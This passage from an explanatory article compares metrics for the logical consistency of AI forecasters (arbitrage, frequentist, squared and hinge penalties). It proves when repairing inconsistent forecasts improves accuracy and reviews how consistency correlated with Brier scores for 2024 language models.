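The matrix has an inverse only if there are as many questions as outcomes, which is true of the seven checks that require an equality. The consequence check has two questions and three possible outcomes, but it doesn't need the method. If the forecasts are in the wrong order, the bettor does best by making the two prices equal, so the paraphrase formula gives the violation.

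### The frequentist metric

Paleka and colleagues also measure violations against random noise. They imagine a forecaster who runs a perfect simulator of the world n times and reports the share of runs in which the event happens. If the true probability is T, the reported share has a random error with variance T(1 − T)/n. They write σ² for 1/n and set σ = 0.05, which corresponds to 400 runs.

For an event and its negation, the true probabilities add up to 1, so only the errors remain:

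F(P) + F(¬P) − 1 = ε₁ + ε₂

If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the sum is

σ√(T(P)(1 − T(P)) + T(¬P)(1 − T(¬P)))

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the metric uses the forecasts in their place. A tuple fails if the gap exceeds 2.58 standard deviations, a limit that the ideal simulator would stay within 99% of the time. Dividing the gap by everything except σ gives the metric:

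v = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001)

A tuple fails if v is greater than 2.58 × 0.05 = 0.129. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score 0.1/√0.491 ≈ 0.143 and fail, while 50% and 59% score 0.128 and just pass. The 0.001 added under the square root prevents division by zero when both forecasts are 0 or 1.

The same reasoning covers the other checks, with some approximation. The conditional check multiplies the forecast for P by the forecast for Q given P, which also multiplies their errors. The metric ignores the product of the two errors because it is much smaller than either error. With the forecasts from the last example (50%, 60% and 20%), v is about 0.18, so the tuple fails under this metric too. For checks that set only a limit, the metric is zero if the forecasts are within the limit. Otherwise, it tests whether noise could explain how far they fall outside it.

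The test makes assumptions that may not fit a language model. It assumes that the errors are independent, as if the forecaster ran 400 new simulations for each question. If it used one batch of runs for both an event and its negation, the two shares would always add up to 1. The test also assumes that errors shrink near 0% and 100%, but if a model overlooks the word "not", its error can be largest at those extremes.

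The choice of 400 runs determines how strict the test is. At 50%, the ideal simulator's standard deviation is 2.5 points, so a model whose answers to the same question vary by 10 points between runs would often fail from noise alone. A failure therefore shows that the forecasts are further apart than the ideal simulator's would usually be, but the model's own noise may still explain the gap. Paleka and colleagues leave estimating a particular forecaster's noise to future work.

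The two metrics have different origins, but for small negation gaps, the square of v is about twice V. For example, forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its negation give v ≈ 0.143 and V ≈ 0.010, so v² and 2V are both about 0.020.

### Squared and hinge penalties

Yuan and colleagues use simpler formulas to train their model. For an event and its negation, the penalty is the squared gap, (F(P) + F(¬P) − 1)². For a partition, it is the square of the difference between the total and 1. For a nested chain, they use a hinge penalty, which is zero if a pair is in the right order and equal to the gap if it isn't:

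max(0, F(Aᵢ) − F(Aᵢ₊₁))

They average the hinge over neighbouring pairs, so longer chains don't automatically get larger penalties. The earlier chain of 40%, 38%, 36%, 34% and 32% has four falls of 2 points and a penalty of 0.02. A chain of 40%, 32%, 32%, 32% and 32% has one fall of 8 points and the same penalty. If they had squared the falls before averaging, the second chain's penalty would be four times the first's.

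They also multiply the chain penalty by 5, which brings it closer to the scale of the others. On their test questions, the original forecasts had average penalties of 0.047 for negation and 0.224 for partitions, but only 0.019 for chains before this multiplication.

The squared penalty for negation can also be read as an arbitrage profit. Paleka and colleagues define their arbitrage metric for any proper score and choose the logarithmic one. If the market maker uses the Brier score instead, the repaired forecast is the ordinary average of a and 1 − b, and the guaranteed profit is (a + b − 1)²/2, which is half the squared penalty. Choosing between the squared penalty and the arbitrage metric is therefore much like choosing between the Brier score and the log score.

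The two pairs with a 10-point gap show the difference.

| Score | 50% and 60% | 89% and 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Squared penalty | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Hinge penalty, for the matching nested pair | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Arbitrage metric | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Frequentist metric | 0.143 | 0.303 |

(The hinge penalty applies to nested events. The matching pairs give 50% to the narrower event and 40% to the wider one, or 99% and 89%.)

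The arbitrage metric is more than five times as high for the second pair, and the frequentist metric is about twice as high. Whether the second pair is worse depends on how someone will use the forecasts. If an insurer relies on a forecast of 1% when the true risk is 11%, it will charge far too little, while a forecast of 50% when the true risk is 60% does much less damage. But an error of 10 points adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score anywhere on the scale, so it makes sense for someone who cares only about the Brier score to treat the two pairs alike.

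The arbitrage metric is also sensitive to rounding near 0 and 1. If the forecast for P is 90%, the violation is 0.050 when the forecast for ¬P is 1%, 0.085 when it is 0.1%, and 0.105 when it is 0%. In the last case, the repaired forecast for P is 100%, because a forecast of exactly 0 has infinite log-odds, which outweigh any finite value. If the forecasts for P and ¬P are both 100%, the violation is infinite. The frequentist metric remains finite in that case, at about 32, because of the added 0.001.

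### Which scores suit gradient descent?

Gradient descent changes a model's parameters in the direction that lowers the penalty, so the penalty's slope matters as well as its size. In the model that Yuan and colleagues train, the raw outputs for the "yes" and "no" tokens determine the log-odds of the forecast. A small change in log-odds changes a forecast F by F(1 − F) times as much, which is a factor of 0.25 at 50% but only about 0.01 at 1% or 99%.

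The next table gives the slope with respect to the log-odds of each forecast, ignoring its sign. A larger number means a stronger correction.

| Forecasts for P and ¬P | Squared penalty | Arbitrage metric |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 0.050 and 0.048 | 0.051 and 0.049 |
| 89% and 1% | 0.020 and 0.002 | 0.076 and 0.024 |
| 99% and 99% | 0.019 and 0.019 | 0.490 and 0.490 |

The two penalties are almost interchangeable for forecasts near 50%, but the squared penalty corrects extreme forecasts too weakly. Giving 99% to both an event and its negation is about as bad a contradiction as a forecaster can produce, yet the correction is weaker than for 50% and 60%. The arbitrage metric avoids this problem because its slope is the difference between the forecast and the repaired forecast, here 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49. The correction is therefore strongest where the forecast has furthest to move. The slope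 never exceeds 1, even where the metric itself is infinite.

The squared penalty, though, needs no repaired forecast or numerical method, and it extends easily to partitions of any length. Its slope shrinks smoothly to zero as the gap closes, so training doesn't keep overshooting. For the same reason, a small gap can remain if another part of the training objective pushes to widen it.

The hinge penalty has a constant slope with respect to the forecasts when they are in the wrong order, so it corrects a 1-point violation as strongly as a 30-point one and can keep two forecasts equal against a weak push toward the wrong order. It has no effect on forecasts that are already in the right order. Its disadvantage is that the slope changes suddenly where the forecasts are equal, which can make them jump back and forth across that point. The frequentist metric's slope also changes abruptly at zero,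 but squaring the metric fixes this.

Other researchers have proposed training on bets with limited stakes. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests using the size of the best Dutch book as a penalty, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* also proposes training on a Dutch-book loss. When linear programming finds the bets, such a penalty is made of flat pieces joined at edges, so it behaves much like a hinge.

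If the model writes its forecast as text, the scores' gradients can't be used to train it, because the written number doesn't change smoothly with the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning can still use any of these scores as a reward, but the arbitrage metric would need a cap to avoid infinite penalties.

### What a pass threshold hides

A pass rate is easier to understand than an average of logarithms, but it leaves out the size of each violation. Paleka and colleagues report both for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. These are some of their results on questions from forecasting sites.

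| Check | Average arbitrage metric | Failures, arbitrage metric | Failures, frequentist metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.07 | 58% | 61% |
| Or | 0.11 | 48% | 50% |
| But | 0.11 | 60% | 79% |
| Conditional | 0.04 | 41% | 52% |
| Expected evidence | 0.04 | 47% | 69% |

o1-mini failed the "or" check less often than the negation check, but its average violation was larger. The negation failures were also far from borderline. Tuples that passed contributed less than 0.01 each, so the ones that failed must have averaged more than 0.1, ten times the threshold. Around 50%, a violation of that size means a gap of more than 30 points. Averages have their own weakness, since a few tuples with forecasts near 0 or 1 can dominate them.

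The failure rate also depends on the metric. On the "but" check, the same forecasts had a failure rate of 60% by one metric and 79% by the other. The frequentist threshold is slightly stricter for forecasts near 50%, where gaps above about 9 points fail rather than 10, but that seems too small to explain all of the difference in failure rates.

The gap that a single threshold allows depends on the forecasts. If a forecaster gives 50% to an event, both metrics tolerate a gap of about 9 points. If it gives 1% to the negation, its forecast for the event must be at least 96%, which is 3 points below the consistent value of 99%. The allowed gap also depends on the number of questions. Forecasts of 50% for P, 50% for Q, 70% for "either" and 40% for "both" miss the and-or condition by 10 points, but they pass under both metrics because the error is spread over four forecasts.

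Forecasts can pass the check on every tuple and still contradict each other across tuples, as in the earlier example of three candidates who each have a 40% chance of winning. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) therefore uses one arbitrage measure for a whole set of forecasts. In its tests on stock market data, forecasts with richer logical relationships were more inconsistent, even for models that did better on simpler tasks. A complete test requires a lot of computation for large sets because it has to consider every possible combination of outcomes, and twenty logically unrelated yes/no questions already have more than a million combinations.

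## What does removing an inconsistency guarantee about accuracy?

In the election example, the forecaster that gave 60% to each party had a slightly worse Brier score than one that gave 50% to each, whoever won. De Finetti proved a general theorem of this kind for squared error in *Theory of Probability* (1974). Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended it to every continuous, strictly proper score. The theorem has two halves:

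- If a set of forecasts is inconsistent, some consistent set gets a better total score in every possible outcome.
- If a set of forecasts is consistent, no other set does at least as well in every possible outcome.

In the first case, the better set is said to dominate the worse one. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) shows that, for a large class of scores, the forecasts that avoid a Dutch book are the same ones that no other set dominates. Domination involves no bets, though, so a forecaster can't avoid it by refusing to bet.

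Predd and colleagues give an example with two events, E and F, where E implies F. They compare an inconsistent forecaster, which gives 95% to E and 55% to F, with a consistent one, which gives 60% to E and 90% to F. The last column below adds a second consistent pair. The numbers are total squared errors, so lower is better.

| Outcome | 95% and 55% | 60% and 90% | 75% and 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
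| E and F happen | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Only F happens | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| Neither happens | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Both consistent pairs beat the inconsistent one in every row, but neither consistent pair beats the other in every row, as the second half of the theorem implies. The last column shows the consistent pair nearest to the original forecasts. Moving inconsistent forecasts to the nearest consistent pair always improves the score in every row.

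### Why the nearest consistent forecasts score better

We can treat a set of n forecasts as a point with n coordinates. Each possible outcome is also a point, with a 1 for every question that resolves yes and a 0 for every question that resolves no. The consistent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of the outcome points, where the weights are the probabilities assigned to the outcomes. For an event and its negation, they form the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). For events E and F, where E implies F, they form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

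A set like this is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Let f be the original forecasts, g the nearest point in the set, and y the outcome. Then

|f − y|² − |g − y|² ≥ |f − g|²

Here |f − y|² is the total squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the coordinates of f and y. The inequality means that replacing f with g, called projection, lowers this error by at least the squared distance from f to g.

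To prove it, take a small step from g towards y, covering a fraction ε of the way. The set is convex, so the step stays inside it and can't end up closer to f than g is:

|f − g − ε(y − g)|² ≥ |f − g|²

Expanding the left side and dividing by ε gives

2(f − g)·(y − g) ≤ ε|y − g|²

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. This holds for every positive ε up to 1, however small, so the left side can't be greater than zero. Now write the original error in terms of g:

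|f − y|² = |f − g|² + |g − y|² − 2(f − g)·(y − g)

The last term, with its minus sign, adds zero or more, which proves the inequality.

The proof requires only a convex set that contains y. A researcher can therefore enforce only some of the constraints, and the guarantee still holds for the distance moved. The proof also works when y represents the true probabilities, because they are consistent too. So projection moves the forecasts closer in total to the true probabilities, by at least the same amount.

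No other replacement can guarantee a larger improvement. If the true probabilities were g, switching from f to another point h would improve the expected total by |f − g|² − |h − g|², which is at most |f − g|². If h improved the total by more than |f − g|² in every outcome, the expected improvement would also be more than |f − g|², which is impossible.

The same geometry also gives the bettor's trades. *Non-Convex Market Makers* (2026) explains that a plane separating a point from the consistent set corresponds to a portfolio that pays more than it costs in every outcome. In the example, moving from 95% and 55% to 75% and 75% lowers the first forecast and raises the second by the same amount. The bettor makes the matching trade by selling one ticket on E and buying one on F, which guarantees a profit of 40 cents if prices stay fixed.

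### Partial moves and moves in other directions

Training rarely removes a violation completely, so the effect of a partial repair matters. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* describes a result by the philosopher Julia Staffel that, for any inconsistent set of beliefs, some small move towards consistency is guaranteed to make them more accurate and less exposed to Dutch books. For squared error, the proof above implies that moving a fraction t of the way to the nearest consistent point guarantees at least t(2 − t) times the improvement guaranteed by moving all the way, so going halfway guarantees at least three quarters of it.

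But the guarantee applies to moves towards that point, and many other moves also reduce the violation. Suppose a forecaster who gives each party 60% changes to 90% and 10%. The violation disappears, but if the first party loses, the total squared error rises from 0.52 to 1.62. The only consistent pairs that improve on the original forecast whoever wins give each party between about 49% and 51%. Training a model until its violations disappear therefore doesn't guarantee better accuracy.

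### The arbitrage metric and the log score

In a logarithmic market, a bettor's profit is the difference between two log scores. The arbitrage metric is therefore the most that replacing the forecasts is guaranteed to improve the log score, summed over all the questions in the tuple. If the forecasts give each party a 60% chance of winning, the total log score is ln 0.6 + ln 0.4 = −1.427 whoever wins. Changing both forecasts to 50% raises it to 2 ln 0.5 = −1.386. The difference is 0.041, the violation calculated earlier.

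Projection offers the same kind of guarantee, with a different way of measuring distance. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, show how to get the distance from any proper score. It is the extra penalty that a forecaster should expect for reporting q when the true probability is p. For the Brier score, this is (p − q)². For the log score, it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

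which is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In their version of the theorem, moving to the nearest consistent forecasts improves the total score by at least the distance, in every outcome. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) gives the corresponding result for markets. A trader's guaranteed profit can't exceed the divergence between the current prices and the nearest consistent ones, and moving the market to those prices earns exactly that profit.

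Each guarantee applies only to its own score. The two repairs produce different probabilities from the earlier forecasts of 89% for an event and 1% for its negation.

| | Forecasts | Total squared error if the event happens | Total squared error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89% and 1% | 0.012 | 1.772 |
| Brier repair | 94% and 6% | 0.007 | 1.767 |
| Log repair | 96.6% and 3.4% | 0.002 | 1.866 |

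The log repair improves the log score whether or not the event happens, but it worsens the Brier score if the event doesn't happen. Someone who judges forecasts by the Brier score therefore can't rely on the arbitrage metric's guarantee.

The log repair also needs care when a forecast is exactly 0 or 100%. In the earlier example of 90% for an event and 0% for its negation, the repair is 100% and 0%. If the event doesn't happen, the original and repaired forecasts both get an infinite penalty, so the repair is no improvement. Predd and colleagues avoid this in their proof by moving the repaired forecasts slightly away from the extremes. Here, 99.9% and 0.1% would get a smaller penalty than the original forecasts whether or not the event happens.

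### When 40% and 50% become 45% and 45%

Yuan and colleagues use a candidate's winning margin to show how projection can affect a correct forecast. The original forecasts give the candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection changes both to 45%. Each forecast moves by 0.05, so total squared error is guaranteed to fall by at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. The next table shows the effect for two possible sets of true probabilities.

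| True probabilities | Total squared error before | Total squared error after | Error of the "at least 1%" forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.020 | 0.005 | Falls from 10 points to 5 |
| 40% and 30% | 0.040 | 0.025 | Rises from 0 to 5 points |

In the second row, the first forecast was right and is now wrong. The total still improves, because the other forecast was 20 points too high and is now 15 points too high.

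In that case, it would have been better to keep the first forecast and lower the second to 40%, which reduces the total error to 0.010. But this repair isn't guaranteed to reduce the error. If the candidate wins by at least 5%, it raises the total squared error from 0.61 to 0.72. It makes sense only if there is reason to trust the first forecast more than the second, which can't be determined from the two probabilities alone. Yuan and colleagues suggest looking at the evidence behind the forecasts, since one may rest on the economy and general polling and the other on a party's internal politics.

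### Nothing is guaranteed for the original question

People usually care about the original question and have generated the others only to check it. The second half of the theorem implies that no repair can guarantee a better score on the original question alone. A single forecast between 0 and 100% is consistent by itself, so any other number would score worse for at least one of the two possible answers. For example, moving from 40% to 45% improves the score if the answer is yes but worsens it if the answer is no.

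Giving the original question more weight doesn't solve the problem, because the more weight it gets, the less its forecast moves. Predd and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if each question has its own proper score, so we could count squared error on the first margin question nine times as heavily as on the second. The repair would then move both forecasts to 41%. The weighted total is guaranteed to improve, but only because the second forecast moves by 9 points.

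The original forecast may still improve on average, depending on how accurate the other forecasts are. For a negation pair, the repaired forecast is the average of a and 1 − b, where a is the forecast for the event and b the forecast for its negation. Its squared error is

(a − y)²/2 + (1 − b − y)²/2 − (a + b − 1)²/4

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The first two terms average the squared errors of the two forecasts, and the third subtracts a quarter of the squared gap. The repair therefore improves the original forecast's average score unless the negation's Brier score is worse by at least half the average squared gap.

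The forecasts that Yuan and colleagues tested were close to this limit. The average Brier scores were 0.1517 for original questions and 0.1765 for their negations, a difference of 0.0248. Half the average squared gap was 0.0234. These averages imply that repairing each pair would have given both questions a score of about 0.152. The negations would have gained a lot, and the originals would have become very slightly worse. (When the researchers enforced all their constraints together, the score on original questions did improve, by 2.8%.)

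### How large the guaranteed gain is

If the probabilities given for an event and its negation add up to 10 points more or less than 100%, adjusting both equally to remove the gap guarantees an improvement of only 0.0025 in the average Brier score over the two questions. The guaranteed improvement grows with the square of the gap, so for a 30-point gap it is nine times as large, or 0.0225.

For the same total excess, the guaranteed gain per question is smaller in a longer partition, because the repair spreads the excess over more forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of three candidates a 40% chance, the total is 20 points too high, and the repair lowers each forecast to 33.3%. The guaranteed gain is about 0.0044 per question, compared with 0.01 when two forecasts share the same excess.

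The guaranteed improvement is a minimum, and the gain can be much larger when the constraint only sets a limit. In the winning-margin example, the total squared error falls by 0.105 if the candidate wins by at least 1% but less than 5%. It falls by exactly 0.005 if the candidate wins by 5% or more, by less than 1%, or not at all. When the constraint is an exact equality, such as negation, the total always falls by exactly the squared distance between the original and repaired forecasts.

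### When the generated question is wrong

The proof requires the actual outcome to be in the convex set, so it fails if the questions are not related in the way the researcher assumed. In the flawed Mars tuple, the correct forecasts were 10% that people would land and go outside, and 85% that nobody would land. A repair that treats the second question as the negation of the first makes both forecasts wrong by changing them to 12.5% and 87.5%. If the crew lands but stays inside, both questions resolve no, and the repair raises the total squared error from 0.733 to 0.781.

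Yuan and colleagues used a language model to reject invalid groups of generated questions. For their test set, it rejected one of 1,581 negations, 25 of 1,587 nested chains and 35 of 404 partitions. The higher rate for partitions, nearly 9%, is unsurprising because a partition has to cover every possibility without overlap. They then reviewed 50 approved groups of each type and found no mistakes. That result is still consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8% in each type, at 95% confidence. Pooling all 150 groups lowers the limit to 2% for the overall error rate, if the three types are equally common.

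### Conditional questions need a different argument

Seven of the ten checks used by Paleka and colleagues involve only sums and bounds, so the forecasts that pass each of them form a convex set. The other three (conditional, chained conditional and expected evidence) multiply forecasts together, and their sets are not convex. For example, the conditional check requires the probability of both P and Q to equal the probability of P times the probability of Q given P. Two forecasters can each pass this check while the average of their forecasts fails it.

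| | P | Q given P | Both | Product of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 20% | 80% | 16% | 16% |
| Second forecaster | 80% | 20% | 16% | 16% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 50% | 16% | 25% |

Averaging these two consistent forecasters produces an inconsistent one. The proof also assumed that every question gets an answer of 0 or 1, but a conditional question can be void.

Inconsistent conditional forecasts can still be dominated if they are scored the right way. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) describes a penalty that counts a conditional forecast only if its condition occurs. Under this penalty, a set of forecasts passes the accuracy test exactly when it passes the betting test. The arbitrage metric also counts conditional forecasts only when their conditions occur, so it still measures a guaranteed gain in log score.

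However, moving to the nearest consistent forecasts no longer guarantees an improvement. The earlier forecasts were 50% for the American AI law, 60% for the Canadian policy given that law, and 20% for both. The table compares the total squared error of two repairs, counting void questions as zero. The first repair moves to the nearest forecasts that meet the conditional constraint. The second changes the forecasts in proportion to the bettor's trades from the earlier example.

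| Outcome | Original: 50%, 60%, 20% | Nearest: 46.3%, 57.0%, 26.4% | Along the trades: 46.7%, 54.5%, 25.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 1.050 | 1.014 | 1.046 |
| American law only | 0.650 | 0.683 | 0.646 |
| No American law | 0.290 | 0.285 | 0.283 |

Moving the forecasts to the nearest point makes them worse if the United States passes the law and Canada doesn't adopt the policy. The second repair improves them slightly in every outcome.

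### Errors that a check can and cannot detect

For an event and its negation, we can divide the error exactly into a part that the check detects and a part that it can't. Let t be the event's true probability. The forecast for the event has an error of e₁ = a − t. The forecast for the negation implies a probability of 1 − b for the event, which has an error of e₂ = 1 − b − t. The gap a + b − 1 is then equal to e₁ − e₂, and

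e₁² + e₂² = (e₁ − e₂)²/2 + (e₁ + e₂)²/2

The first part on the right is half the squared gap, which the check detects and projection removes completely. The second part depends on the average of the two errors, which the check can't detect and projection doesn't change. The table gives three examples for an event with a true probability of 40%.

| Forecasts for the event and its negation | Errors e₁ and e₂, in points | Visible part | Invisible part | Repaired forecast for the event |
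|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | +10 and −10 | 0.02 | 0 | 40% |
| 60% and 60% | +20 and 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 70% and 30% | +30 and +30 | 0 | 0.18 | 70% |

The first two pairs have the same violation, but the repair corrects one completely and leaves the other still wrong by 10 points. The third pair passes the check even though it is the least accurate. A forecaster could produce it by finding the same misleading article when researching each question.

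Repairing the pair removes, on average, half of the squared error caused by independent noise and none of the squared error caused by a shared mistake. Suppose both errors contain the same mistake s, plus separate random noise with variance σ². On average, the visible part of the total squared error is σ², which the repair removes, and the invisible part is 2s² + σ², which remains. With a shared mistake of 15 points and noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected total squared error falls from 0.065 to 0.055.

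Averaging several runs of the forecaster on each question also reduces the noise, without using any logical relation between the questions. Ten independent runs divide the variance of the noise by ten, so the total error falls to 0.047 and the average squared negation gap falls by 90%, but the shared mistake doesn't change. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs, the average squared gap fell by 76%. Independent noise alone would have produced a fall of 90%, so some of the disagreement between the forecasts for a question and its negation seems to persist from run to run.

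If we know how noisy each forecast is, we can repair an inconsistency better than by treating the forecasts equally. Hess and Levine consider forecasts that are observed frequencies from independent trials, much like the simulated runs behind the frequentist metric. They derive the consistent probabilities that make the observed frequencies most likely. In the winning-margin example, suppose the 40% came from 400 simulated runs and the 50% from 100. The best estimate is then 42% for both, so the better-supported forecast moves by only 2 points. This method assumes the forecasts differ from the truth only through sampling noise. If the simulator is biased, more runs will make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the truth.

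## Are more consistent forecasters more accurate?

De Finetti's theorem compares inconsistent forecasts with a repaired version of the same forecasts. It doesn't tell us whether a forecaster with small violations is more accurate than a different forecaster with large ones. That is an empirical question, and it is easy to confuse three claims about it:

- Better forecasters are more consistent.
- A forecaster makes larger errors on the questions where it contradicts itself.
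- Making a forecaster more consistent makes it more accurate.

If better forecasters are more consistent, developers can use consistency checks to compare models before any question resolves. If a forecaster errs more where it contradicts itself, users can tell which of its forecasts to distrust. Even if both claims are true, training a forecaster to be more consistent may not make it more accurate. Something else could cause both consistency and accuracy, just as children with bigger feet read better because they are older. Researchers can test the first two claims by observing existing forecasters, but to find out whether training helps, they have to change a forecaster.

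### Fifteen forecasters from 2024

Paleka and colleagues ran the main test of whether better forecasters are more consistent. They used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Meta's Llama 3.1 in three sizes. One prompt asked for only a probability. Another asked the model to write out detailed reasoning first, and GPT-4o-mini then extracted the probability. They tested most models with both prompts, which made 15 forecasters. Each forecaster received the question, its resolution criteria and its dates, but could not search the web.

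The forecasters answered two sets of original questions. The first contained 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold that resolved between May and mid-August 2024. The second contained 1,000 questions that were based on news articles and resolved in July and August. Questions written from news articles tend to resolve yes, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. To correct for this, the researchers had GPT-4o write variants of each question with one or two details changed. For example, a question about whether Tesla would complete a software upgrade for 1.5 million vehicles in China became one about Ford in the United States. More than three quarters of the 1,000 questions were variants. A model with web access looked up the answers and was wrong less than 5% of the time. Because of these errors, the researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which penalizes a confident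 forecast less than the log score does when the recorded answer is wrong.

Each forecaster also answered 5,000 question tuples, 500 for each of the ten checks, except o1-preview, which answered only 50 per check because it was expensive. This gave every forecaster an average violation on each check and a Brier score on the original questions. The researchers then measured how violations correlated with Brier scores across forecasters.

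The analysis left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. This removed at least the smallest Llama model with the basic prompt. Keeping such forecasters would have favoured the hypothesis, because one very inaccurate and very inconsistent forecaster can produce a high correlation by itself.

### The correlations

A positive number in the table means that forecasters with larger violations had worse Brier scores.

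| Check | Arbitrage metric, market questions | Arbitrage metric, news questions | Frequentist metric, market questions | Frequentist metric, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
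| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| All checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The combined violations correlate with worse accuracy in all four columns, and Paleka and colleagues call the relationship strong in the abstract of their conference version. Results for the individual checks vary much more. Violations of the conditional check predict worse accuracy well in all four columns. Violations of the "or" check predict accuracy poorly on market questions, and on news questions they correlate with better accuracy.

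With so few forecasters, chance could produce much of this variation. At most 14 forecasters remained after the exclusion, and we can estimate the uncertainty with Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of forecasters. For the correlation of 0.92, z is 1.59, and the 95% interval extends 1.96/√11 = 0.59 on each side of it. Converting the endpoints back to correlations gives a range from 0.76 to 0.97.

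| Correlation | Estimate | 95% interval with 14 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, market questions, arbitrage metric | 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| Conditional, news questions, arbitrage metric | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.90 |
| Negation, market questions, arbitrage metric | 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.86 |
| Negation, news questions, arbitrage metric | −0.36 | −0.75 to 0.21 |
| All checks, lowest of the four | 0.49 | −0.05 to 0.81 |
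| All checks, highest of the four | 0.85 | 0.58 to 0.95 |

These intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the 15 forecasters as independent draws from a larger population. The forecasters came from nine model versions made by three companies, and two prompts for the same model are unlikely to give independent evidence. The figure of 0.92 is also the highest of 40 correlations, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Still, the conditional check had a correlation of at least 0.69 in every column, so its high correlation is unlikely to be pure luck. Paleka and colleagues say their selection of forecasters was limited and may not represent future ones.

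### Why negation may have pointed the wrong way

The interval for −0.36 includes zero, so this result is weak evidence that more consistent forecasters did worse. But it is far enough below the 0.60 on market questions that the two sets of questions may really differ.

One possible reason is the way the researchers wrote the news questions. If most of the altered questions resolved no, a forecaster that tended to give low probabilities would have had an advantage. The Brier score covered only the original questions, so this tendency would not have lowered the forecaster's measured accuracy even if it led to absurd answers on the negations.

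Suppose that one fifth of the original questions resolve yes.

| Forecaster | Forecast for every original question | Forecast for every negation | Gap | Brier score on original questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 20% | 20% | 20% | 60 points | 0.16 |
| Consistent | 40% | 60% | none | 0.20 |

The forecaster that gives 20% for every question scores best on accuracy despite its enormous consistency violations. A few forecasters with a milder form of this tendency could make the correlation between consistency and accuracy negative.

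### Checks that hedging can't pass

Under the arbitrage metric, the "but", conditional and chained conditional checks had the highest correlations with accuracy on news questions, from 0.63 to 0.75. The "and" check came next at 0.54, and none of the others exceeded 0.21. The top three may have correlated best because they are the only checks that a forecaster can't pass by always answering 50%.

The failure rates of two OpenAI models from 2024 fit this explanation. Each rate is the share of tuples made from news questions that failed under the arbitrage metric.

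| Check | GPT-4o-mini | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 27% | 53% |
| Consequence | 10% | 18% |
| And | 20% | 23% |
| Or | 13% | 48% |
| And-or | 38% | 57% |
| Expected evidence | 27% | 45% |
| But | 75% | 63% |
| Conditional | 88% | 66% |
| Chained conditional | 85% | 54% |

GPT-4o-mini did better than the reasoning model on seven checks, the same seven that a constant forecast of 50% would pass. Its average violation on the conditional check was 0.062. A forecaster that always said 50% would score 0.069, because its two forecasts of 50% would imply a 25% chance that both events happen, but it would give that 50% too. GPT-4o-mini did not answer 50% to everything, since its Brier score on the news questions was 0.185. But if its answers stayed too close to a default value, it would look good on paraphrases and bad on conditionals.

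GPT-4o-mini scored an average of 0.030 over all ten checks, and o1-mini scored 0.06. An overall consistency score can therefore favour a forecaster that moves its probabilities too little, and I expect model rankings based on such a score to depend a good deal on which checks are included.

### General capability as a common cause

Larger and better-trained models might be more capable in general. They misread fewer questions, which reduces consistency violations, and they know more about the world, which improves accuracy. Consistency and accuracy would then rise together even if neither affected the other. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their result.

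The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, as a comparison. The models' error rates on its college-level questions correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news questions. The combined consistency scores correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.62 to 0.85 on market questions and 0.49 to 0.66 on news questions. This suggests that consistency checks measure something relevant to forecasting that an exam doesn't. But the interval for the 0.55 correlation runs from 0.03 to 0.84, so the experiment is too small to show that consistency predicts accuracy better than MMLU does.

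Comparing these correlations also doesn't tell us how much of the relationship would remain among models with equal exam scores. That depends on the correlation between violations and exam errors. Let C stand for violations, B for the Brier score and M for exam errors. The partial correlation, which removes whatever exam errors can predict, is

(r(C,B) − r(C,M) × r(B,M)) / √((1 − r(C,M)²)(1 − r(B,M)²))

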